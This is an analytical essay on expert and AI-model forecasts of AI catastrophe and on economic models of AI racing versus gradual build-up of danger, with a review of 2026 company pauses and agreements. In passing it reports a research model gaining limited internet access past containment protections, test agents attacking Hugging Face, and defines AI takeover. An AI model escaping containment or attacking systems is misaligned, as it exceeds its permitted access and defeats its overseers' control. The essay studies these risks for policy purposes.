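The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts made in May and June 2026 by the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in 2025 with 339 experts. The panel estimated the chance of a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. If AI remains just a capable assistant, the median estimate is 0.08 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median estimate is 1 percent by 2030 and 10 percent by 2100.

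The median unconditional expert forecast for 2030 is 0.3 percent. That is consistent with a probability of about 24 percent for rapid progress, since 0.24 × 1 + 0.76 × 0.08 ≈ 0.3. This check is rough because it ignores intermediate scenarios and because medians across experts need not combine the way one person's estimates should.

In 2025, the average expert on the same panel predicted that 23 percent of panelists would say in 2030 that events had most resembled the rapid scenario. This measures something different from the earlier finding, so it does not directly confirm it. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first reported the figure as a plain probability and corrected the wording after criticism.

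Conditional forecasts also don't isolate cause and effect, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* explains. A world with rapid AI progress may also have fiercer competition and weaker regulation, which could account for some of the difference between the two scenarios. However, optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress itself raises the risk by leaving society less time to adapt. This shows that the panelists widely accept the idea of a shrinking margin, but not that they have measured it.

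The institute now collects forecasts from AI models too. In its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), four leading models gave a median probability of AI catastrophe of 0.47 percent by 2030 and 6 percent by 2050. The institute also asked how the risk depends on the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the models forecast a top score of 176 by March 2027. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, its estimated probability of catastrophe by 2030 rose, typically by a factor of 1.42. This is a rare attempt to link the index to a probability of catastrophe, but the link comes from the models' judgment. AI matched superforecasters on the institute's general forecasting test in July 2026, but it did significantly worse on conditional questions in an earlier test.

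All these totals can be converted to average hazard rates. If $P$ is the total probability by a given date, the cumulative hazard up to that date is $-\ln(1-P)$. The average yearly rate between two dates is the difference in their cumulative hazards divided by the number of years between them. The superforecasters' totals come from Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article.

| Forecast | 2026–2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
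|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | 0.07% a year | 0.09% | 0.06% |
| LEAP superforecasters | 0.02% | 0.04% | 0.03% |
| LEAP experts, if progress is rapid | 0.22% | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| Four AI models | 0.11% | 0.29% | 0.14% |

Unless rapid progress is assumed, the hazard rises after 2030 and falls after 2050, much like Trammell and Aschenbrenner's Kuznets curve. Under that assumption, it is already high this decade. These rates are averages, so the hazard could briefly be much higher. All of the rates are far below the 1 percent a month in the AI Futures Project's proposed rule.

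### Why surveys disagree

Some of the most quoted figures come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, about 15 percent of those invited. One question asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. A minority gave very large numbers, which pulled the mean well above the median. The question had no deadline, so the answers can't be converted to a yearly risk.

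Survey results can depend more on who is asked than on what they know. The same paper reports that the audience of a Harvard event on AI risk, asked a similar question beforehand, gave an average answer of 50.5 percent. Attendees were probably more worried than most people, and their question, unlike the researchers' version, assumed that AI development continues unimpeded. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 AI models the question the researchers had answered. The models' typical answer was twice the researchers' median, but models learn from what people write, so this is hardly an independent opinion.

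For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 researchers and asked an open question about what worried them most. Existential threat was not the most common answer. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54 percent thought AI had more benefits than risks and 9 percent thought the reverse. These results are compatible with those of the 2023 survey, because someone can expect AI to do more good than harm and still see a 5 percent chance of extinction. They date from the summer of 2024, before the first reasoning models.

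*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts, reports the highest estimates from a large expert panel. It defined catastrophe as, for example, more than 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses. In late 2025, the experts estimated a 21.5 percent chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause such harm within five years without new protections, and a 21 percent chance for weapons and cyberattacks. Both estimates fell to 12 percent with practical, cost-effective protections. The experts could revise their answers after reading one another's reasons, but each rated only risks in their own field, and people who study a risk may take it more seriously.

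The definition explains much of the gap between 21 percent and LEAP's 0.3 percent, but not all of it. LEAP's experts also estimated the chance of a single AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave it a 62 percent chance by 2050 and, if it happened, a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031. Together these imply about 16 percent by 2031, which is lower than the other survey's 21 percent even though LEAP's death threshold here was far lower. The other survey counted harm to things like democratic norms and didn't require a single event, which may account for some of the difference, and the rest probably comes from who took part.

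None of these surveys has separate questions about a sudden takeover and a gradual loss of control, although Chin treats them as distinct risks. The institute asks AI models about human disempowerment separately from mass death, but that doesn't distinguish a fast loss of control from a slow one. Someone who expects the prosperous disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe could answer 50 percent to the researchers' question and almost zero to LEAP's, which counts only deaths. The surveys therefore provide no estimate of how much of the total risk comes from accumulation.

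### Individual estimates and skeptics

Paul Christiano's estimates are among the most alarming from anyone who has worked in both industry and government. In September 2026, according to Inc. Russia, he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 percent within one year and 15 percent within three. These figures imply a risk of about 6 percent in each of the second and third years if the preceding years pass safely, so he expects the annual risk to rise.

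In his November lectures, Christiano gave roughly even odds of an AI takeover if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. The AI Futures Project's 75 percent estimate is also for full-speed development. Christiano hopes the true probability is much lower because he doesn't expect development to be that fast, but he considers the risk exceptionally high even with realistic policies. He defines a takeover as AI systems controlling events on Earth as humans do now. A person who tried to stop them would have as little effect as one who tried to stop the US military. He acknowledges that no quantitative model or set of comparable past events supports any particular number.

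Estimates from other well-known researchers span nearly the whole range. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Eliezer Yudkowsky at above 95 percent and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, at below 0.01 percent. In a poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts described in Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematicians gave 60 to 80 percent and others thought the evidence very weak. A third group said too little was known to give an estimate, so a median leaves them out.

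The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which 22 people who disagreed about AI risk discussed their reasons with each other. The concerned group ended at a 20 percent chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 and the skeptical group at 0.12 percent. Neither group had changed its estimate much, and both expected evidence from the next few years to close little of the gap.

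The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, describes disagreement among experts rather than giving a numerical estimate of the risk. Its first edition, in January 2025, said that some experts considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. The 2026 edition, with contributions from 100 experts, again found no consensus. Bengio himself told Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* that AI is advancing much faster than people's ability to manage its risks. If he is right, the safety margin is shrinking, whatever its size.

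*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, from the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, argues that governments are used to probabilities from tested methods and may trust a guess just as much. It adds that officials who impose burdens on people owe them an explanation, which a bare probability can't provide. The objection is strong against using a figure like 10 percent to justify a particular law, but weaker against estimates that show the smaller estimates they are built from, as the bioterrorism model does, or that compare the same risk with and without a safeguard. One of the newsletter's writers advises LEAP and considers it extremely valuable.

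### Whether estimates have risen with capability

If experts thought the safety margin was shrinking, their estimates of catastrophic risk should have risen as AI improved. The evidence is mixed. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers, the date by which they saw an even chance of AI outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, but their median estimate of the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment stayed at 5 percent.

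The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament included almost the same question as LEAP did in 2026. The experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 12 percent in the tournament and 5 percent in LEAP. AI had become far more capable in between, so the most likely explanation for the drop is a change in who took part. About 42 percent of the tournament's experts had attended meetings of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common.

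The superforecasters' median for 2100 barely changed, from 2.1 to 2.4 percent, but their median for 2030 rose from 0.01 to 0.1 percent, even though nearly half of the forecast period had passed. They seem to expect some of the risk sooner without thinking the total is much higher. However, changes between such small probabilities are hard to interpret, and the two groups may not have had the same members.

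Asking the same people again avoids that problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports that when LEAP asked its panelists again about AI's effect on society by 2040, they expected a larger effect than they had nine months earlier. The question covers benefits as well as harms, so the answers can't show whether panelists also became more worried.

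Individual estimates are just as easy to misread. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Christiano at 46 percent, which was his 2023 estimate of the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future in some way within ten years of building powerful AI. That figure is close to his recent even odds, but his 2023 estimate for an AI takeover was 22 percent, and it did not assume full speed.

LEAP's catastrophe survey closed in June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face attack. Panelists would probably give higher risk estimates if surveyed again, but publicity about the attack could contribute to the increase, as could the evidence from it. Asking the same panelists about biological risk would help to distinguish these effects, because the attack provided little evidence about that risk. If their estimates of biological risk rose just as much, general alarm would be the better explanation.

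### What can be checked

Even a decade without a catastrophe would do little to settle who is right. Someone who starts out thinking a yearly risk of 4 percent and one of 0.1 percent are equally likely should still give the higher figure a 40 percent chance afterward.

Forecasters can build a record on smaller harms, and *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) suggests that these may reveal something about larger ones. So far, forecasters have underestimated AI's performance on the virology test and overestimated it in the laboratory.

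Cybercrime losses will also test the panel's forecasts. Losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025. LEAP's median expert predicts $25 billion for 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. For 2031, the predictions are $46 billion and $70 billion. Accurate predictions would be a good reason to trust the panel about other frequent harms, such as fraud or data theft, but much weaker support for its estimate of the chance that AI will kill a tenth of humanity, because that depends on how well defenses work in conditions nobody has seen.

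## Gradual accumulation compared with an AI race

A forecast of catastrophe is consistent with more than one cause. The safety margin could shrink because developers racing to be first give up safety they would otherwise have kept. It could also shrink with only one developer, whose safety effort never falls, if the danger grows faster than that effort can reduce it.

Gradual accumulation and a race can combine. In the earlier invented example, where danger doubles every 6 months and protection halves the danger every 8 months, a lone developer faces a 28 percent chance of catastrophe within five years. If competition with a rival led the developer to cut its safety work so that each halving took 12 months, the chance would be 66 percent. Ending the competition would only lower it to 28 percent.

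### A model in which all the danger comes from rivals

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled a pure race in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 minus that team's safety level. Capability mostly decides who wins when $\mu$ is large, but a team can win by skimping on safety when $\mu$ is small.

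The model also includes enmity, $e$, which is how much a team minds losing. A team with $e = 0$ doesn't care who succeeds, while a team with $e = 1$ considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are $n$ teams and none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety $s$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning is worth $se$ more than losing to an equally careful rival. But the team would have won anyway in $1/n$ of cases, and in those it now causes a disaster more often, which costs it $\varepsilon/n$. The gain and the cost balance when

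$$s = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With more rivals, each team is less likely to win anyway, so it has less to lose by cutting safety.

The formulas give the following chances of disaster when $\mu$ is 2 and enmity is 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
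| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

This race is more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut safety. The leader's safety level is then its lead divided by the enmity. With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.3 means a 70 percent chance of disaster, and a lead of 1 or more means no chance of disaster.

Adding teams can lower the danger when each team knows its own capability but not the others'. In that case only weak teams take risks, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak. For example, when $\mu$ is 6 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 2.1 to 0.5 percent. Lower enmity always reduces the risk. In the table's case of five teams that know nothing, halving enmity cuts the risk from 60 to 20 percent.

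In this model, a team with no rivals would choose complete safety and face no risk. Complete safety is always available, and its only drawback is slower development. The model therefore excludes dangers that developers don't yet know how to remove, which are the main concern about accumulation.

People seem to take more risks when they are losing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants responded to their opponent's previous choice and that those who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), in which language models play the same kind of game, describes the rules. A safe step moves a company forward by 1 and an unsafe step by 1.5. Whoever is ahead after a hidden number of rounds wins a prize, but each unsafe step the winner took increases its risk of a setback. The game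 is far simpler than AI development, and the setback hurts only the winner, whereas an AI catastrophe could hurt everyone.

### When rivals can respond to each other

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their safety level once, whereas real companies can watch one another and adjust. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment, from pausing to racing at full speed. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises steadily at a fraction $g$ of full speed. The firms are safe while both stay at or below the threshold. When either is above it, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the hazard depends on how far the leading firm is above the threshold.

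That distance is the negative of the safety margin. If the leader races, the distance grows at rate $1-g$, even though safety never slows down. The model therefore includes both accumulation and rivalry.

Each unit of capability raises a firm's own profits at a rate $\alpha$ and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate $\beta$. As an invented example, suppose a racing firm gains one unit a year, which raises its own profits by about 20 percent and lowers its rival's by about 10 percent. Safety advances half as fast, and the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. The outcome then depends on that hazard:

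| Yearly hazard above the threshold | Stable outcomes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | Racing | Racing adds more to profits than the hazard takes away |
| 5% to 10% | Racing or pacing | Both firms prefer pacing, but neither gains by slowing down if the other never will |
| Above 10% | Pacing | Even if the rival never slows down, the leader gains by slowing down for a while |

The lower cutoff, $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ or 0.5 × 10 percent, is how much faster profits grow when both firms race than when both keep pace with safety. The upper cutoff, $(1-g)\alpha$ or 0.5 × 20 percent, is the growth a firm gives up if it slows down alone. An outcome is stable, or an equilibrium, if neither firm could do better by changing only its own plan.

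These firms would still race at a hazard just under 5 percent a year, which amounts to a 39 percent chance of disaster in ten years. They accept this risk because they would lose only their profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also cared about the harm to society would find it easier to hold back.

In the middle range, two firms can get stuck in a race that neither wants. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis answered "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if all his competitors joined. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

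Accumulated danger can also make restraint less attractive. If the hazard in the example is 8 percent a year and firms discount future profits by 12 percent a year, two equally capable firms would wait up to about three years for safety to catch up. If it would take longer, they would rather keep racing, because by waiting they would give up too much growth while the danger continued. After about three years of racing above the threshold, safety would be far enough behind that they would no longer choose to wait.

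*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic about whether danger deters a race. It argues that a developer faces the same risk of a shared catastrophe whether it moves first or lets a rival do so, which leaves only the fear of being second to influence its choice. That would be right if the rival were about to create the same danger anyway. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader can lower the hazard immediately by slowing down, at least until the follower catches up, so a large enough hazard deters it from racing. A shared danger is therefore more likely to restrain a company with a clear lead than one whose rivals are level with it.

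### Why hidden progress makes restraint harder

Companies use their newest models internally before they release them. To study this, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm's progress stays hidden for a fixed period, until it deploys the model. A firm that is supposed to be pacing can secretly race during that period. By the time its rival notices and starts racing too, the cheater has a lead that the rival can't close.

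The delay an agreement can survive depends heavily on the hazard. In the invented example, pacing can survive delays of up to about 17 months if the hazard is 5.5 percent a year, but only about 3 months if it is 5.1 percent. Below 5 percent, pacing fails even with no delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for example through an outside evaluator such as METR.

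This seems to contradict the earlier finding that information makes a race more dangerous. The difference is that the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* set their safety level only once, based on what they know, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can slow down together and resume racing if one of them cheats. AI companies have been able to respond to one another for years, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is probably the better guide to whether they should share information about their progress.

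However, the model also assumes that an AI system creates no danger until its developer deploys it. The attack on Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was still testing shows this is wrong. Hidden AI systems may weaken restraint even more than the model implies, since a secret race could cause a disaster before anyone outside the company knew the race was happening.

### Why a monopolist would take risks too

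Eliminating all rivals would not remove the danger. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study firms that advance until they decide to stop for good. In their model, all the danger comes from developing the technology, so it ends when the firms stop. A monopolist continues as long as the percentage increase in profits from the next advance is greater than the chance that the advance destroys those profits. It stops when the two are equal, so if it develops the technology at all, it continues until that chance is well above zero.

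Suppose each advance raises profits by 10 percent, and the hazard rises evenly from zero by 1 percentage point per advance. The monopolist stops after ten advances, when the next would carry a 10 percent risk. By then the cumulative hazard is ½ × 10 × 0.10 = 0.5, and the total chance of catastrophe is 39 percent. If competition increased the gain from each advance to 15 percent, firms could go as far as 15 advances, with a total chance of 68 percent, so most of the danger in this example would exist without a race.

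Fudenberg and Koh prove that when firms can see each other stop, at least one firm always goes as far as a monopolist would, so competition can only add to the danger. The monopolist in their model cares only about profits. A government or a company that also valued people's lives would stop earlier, but it would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

The conclusion of *Racing to Ruin* considers what happens if the danger continues after firms stop. Stopping then saves a firm only from the extra hazard that the next advance would add. If $\lambda$ is the permanent hazard, $\lambda'$ is the amount that an advance adds to it, and $r$ is the discount rate, the firm stops when the gain from an advance is no more than

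$$\frac{\lambda'}{r+\lambda}.$$

Suppose a firm makes one advance a year, each advance adds 1 percentage point to the permanent yearly hazard, and the discount rate is 5 percent. When the hazard is 1 percent, an advance costs the firm about 17 percent of the value of its future profits, so it would refuse a gain of 10 percent. When the hazard is 10 percent, the same advance costs only about 7 percent, so the firm would accept that gain, because it has less expected future profit to lose. A firm that lets permanent hazard build up may therefore become more willing to add to it, even without rivals.

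### Eighteen months or 69

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) extends Gan's single-lab takeoff model to three competing companies. Each company chooses how much of its compute to use for capability research, while safety research always gets 5 percent. Racing leaves less time for safety research to work, even though the companies never cut their safety effort. A common rule sets the same share for capability research at all three companies, at the level that is best for them jointly.

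| Arrangement | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing companies | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two racing companies | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five racing companies | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

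The companies race for two reasons. They compete for commercial leadership, and a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5. Each company also counts only a third of the hazard its speed adds, because the other two bear the rest. Under the common rule, the companies accept another month of delay if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025, whereas a racing company requires a reduction of at least 0.083, about 33 times as much.

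The share of the danger that comes from the contest depends on which of the two forces is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the reduction that the common rule achieves. If companies first counted all the hazard from their own research, the risk would fall to 33 percent, and removing the contest would then account for only 39 percent of the total reduction. The average of the two shares is 65 percent. The order matters because the forces multiply each other. A company that ignores two thirds of the hazard finds every advantage of speed, including the prize, three times as attractive.

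The split also depends on how dangerous full-speed development is. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, removing the contest accounts for 69 percent of the reduction when it comes first and 20 percent when it comes second, an average of 44 percent. With that lower starting risk, the common rule lowers the risk by 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the main case.

Gan assumed that racing companies use half their compute for capability research, then chose the strength of the contest that would lead them to do so. The strength is therefore not based on data about AI companies, and the model attributes to the contest all the speed that its other forces can't explain. In reality, some of that speed may come from optimism. If the risk at full speed is below about 12 percent, the companies would use at least half their compute for capability research even without a contest.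 By the same calculation, if the risk is below about 4 percent, even the common rule would allow them to do so.

This matters because many people expect a risk in that range. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10 percent, even if progress is rapid. A company that shared this view might develop AI at full speed even without much pressure from rivals.

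The table also shows that danger would remain after the race ended. If fear of China limited the delay to 12 months, the best common rule would still leave a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

### What companies did in 2026

Calls to slow down show that many people in the industry consider the current pace too fast. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing. Amodei called for pacing in September, and according to Fudenberg and Koh, Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon supported him. This is what one would expect if companies were stuck in a race that none of them wanted. But critics have warned that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. A company that expects this benefit might support pacing even if it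 felt no pressure to race, so these statements are weaker evidence than a decision against the company's own interests would be.

OpenAI has paused some of its work without waiting for its rivals. According to Axios, it announced on August 18 that it would pause some reinforcement learning for two weeks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says the company later stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. Competition didn't prevent these pauses. But both were short, and the second followed a containment failure, so they don't show that OpenAI would accept a long delay as a precaution. They also fit the accumulation explanation, because the model had become capable enough to get past protections meant to contain it.

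Anthropic's delay was more clearly a precaution. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company was moving the initial training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no specific incident prompted the decision. Amodei called the delay substantial because US companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* modeled the delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days.

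The delay may be significant for Anthropic but do little to slow the industry, since its rivals can keep training and Anthropic continued smaller-scale research. In Gan's model, if one of three companies slows to the level set by the common rule, the other two cut their research only from 50 to 35 percent of compute. The total risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is about a quarter of the reduction when the rule binds all three.

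Investors didn't obviously punish the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that a stock index company was adding Anthropic to its indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares. Anthropic had disclosed in an October filing that it had delayed training for more than a month, so the news was partly old. The same filing warned investors that safety measures could slow its gains in capability relative to competitors. That warning is better evidence of competitive pressure than a speech, because a company can face legal consequences for misleading investors.

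Tech Trenches also complains that nobody outside Anthropic can check either the original training date or the new one. This is the problem of hidden progress in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Even a sincere delay gives rivals little reason to slow down if they can't verify it.

Amodei said in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up a large part of a lead of several months. If so, Anthropic traded some of its lead for safety, as the leader does in *Racing to the Precipice*. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but says that at other times it doesn't. Anthropic hopes to start a "race to the top" by showing that responsible practices are possible and pushing others to copy them. Mowshowitz objects that it is also racing to superintelligence,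 which encourages its rivals to do the same, and that it could set a good example from second place.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence shows that competitors can agree most easily on safety controls and oversight. On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia promised four layers of protection: internal safety controls, a team to make sure the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. Gan notes that the accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't cover the speed of development.

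In his model, the accord would not slow the race, because each company would still gain as much from speeding up. Better audits could lead companies to do more safety research, but the companies would then race faster. If each company raised its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, capability research would grow from 50 to 75 percent of compute, leaving less to serve customers, and the risk would fall only to 54 percent. With the same safety share under a common rule, the risk would be 4 percent. The accord may still make AI safer, but it is weak evidence that companies can restrain one another, since none of them had to slow down.

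### Observations that would separate the explanations

To find out how much of the danger comes from racing, researchers could look at what companies do when competition changes but the technology doesn't. The following observations would help:

| Observation | If racing is the main cause | If accumulation is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| A company gains a long lead | It spends more time on safety | Its pace and safety effort barely change |
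| A rival releases a stronger model | Other companies shorten their safety tests | Testing time stays the same |
| Serious incidents increase | Safety effort fell first | Safety effort was steady or rising |
| A binding rule slows every company equally | Safety effort rises and incidents fall | Incidents continue as companies use existing models more widely |
| One developer dominates a market | It is noticeably more careful | Danger still grows with capability and use |

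No single observation would settle the matter. For example, a company might shorten its tests because it has become more efficient, and a rule that slowed development would also give safety research more time. Knowing how much risk each company's leaders privately expect would help. Competition is a likely reason if they think the danger is high and go fast anyway. If they think the danger is low, they may be mistaken, and reducing competition would do little to change their minds.

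The evidence so far is mixed. In FAR.AI's July tests of how well models resist misuse, the two poorly protected models were also less capable than the two well-protected ones. This fits the finding that players who fall behind take more risks. But the comparison covers only four models, and companies may also protect weaker models less because they think those models need less protection.

According to WPXI, METR estimated that Anthropic is improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speedup to help from AI. A monopolist could get the same help. If AI speeds up capability research more than safety research, the safety margin could shrink even if competition stayed the same.

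### Why the remedies differ

An agreement that slows every company equally removes much of the reason to race, because nobody falls behind by complying. But it doesn't by itself limit how much danger builds up. Suppose two companies agree to advance only as fast as safety does, but overestimate how safe their models are and leave a constant 0.2 percent chance of catastrophe each month. Even if both kept their promise, the chance of catastrophe over ten years would be 21 percent. To prevent this, the agreement would also need to limit the total risk from all companies, including the risk from models already in use.

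A limit on total risk would be hard to enforce without an agreement about the race, because each company would want a larger share of the permitted risk and would have reason to underestimate the risk it creates. The two remedies therefore work best together, with outside evaluators who can check how fast a company is advancing and how much risk it creates.

Some remedies for racing could leave considerable risk in place or make other dangers worse. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, but in *Racing to Ruin* a monopolist still accepts considerable risk. Gan finds that if every company immediately published all its capability research, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace of the common rule. His model includes only the danger of AI escaping human control. Publishing everything would also help criminals and foreign rivals, and a company that kept some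 of its research private could still race.

Competition between countries complicates both remedies. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the leader pauses alone, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. This is because about four fifths of the follower's progress comes from the leader's discoveries at first, and that help fades as the gap closes. Some domestic rules can also raise global risk. A monthly ceiling on risk, or a rule that companies use only older models for AI research, slows the leader mostly late in the takeoff, when the follower can catch up at a dangerous level of capability.

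If both countries pause, each must be able to detect secret development in time to respond. But compute keeps growing during the pause, so the later a country cheats, the faster it can advance. In Gan's example, the follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but less than 6 after two years. The monitoring needed to deter cheating also becomes more expensive, and after about 19 months it costs more than the agreement is worth to one of the countries. The gradual growth of compute can thus end an agreement to stop racing even if neither country has cheated.

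Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to almost 32 months, and doubling it would make the agreement unworkable from the start. If both countries committed to additional safety research and could verify each other's work, the agreement would last more than 25 months. That research would also reduce the danger from their existing models, which a pause alone would not do.
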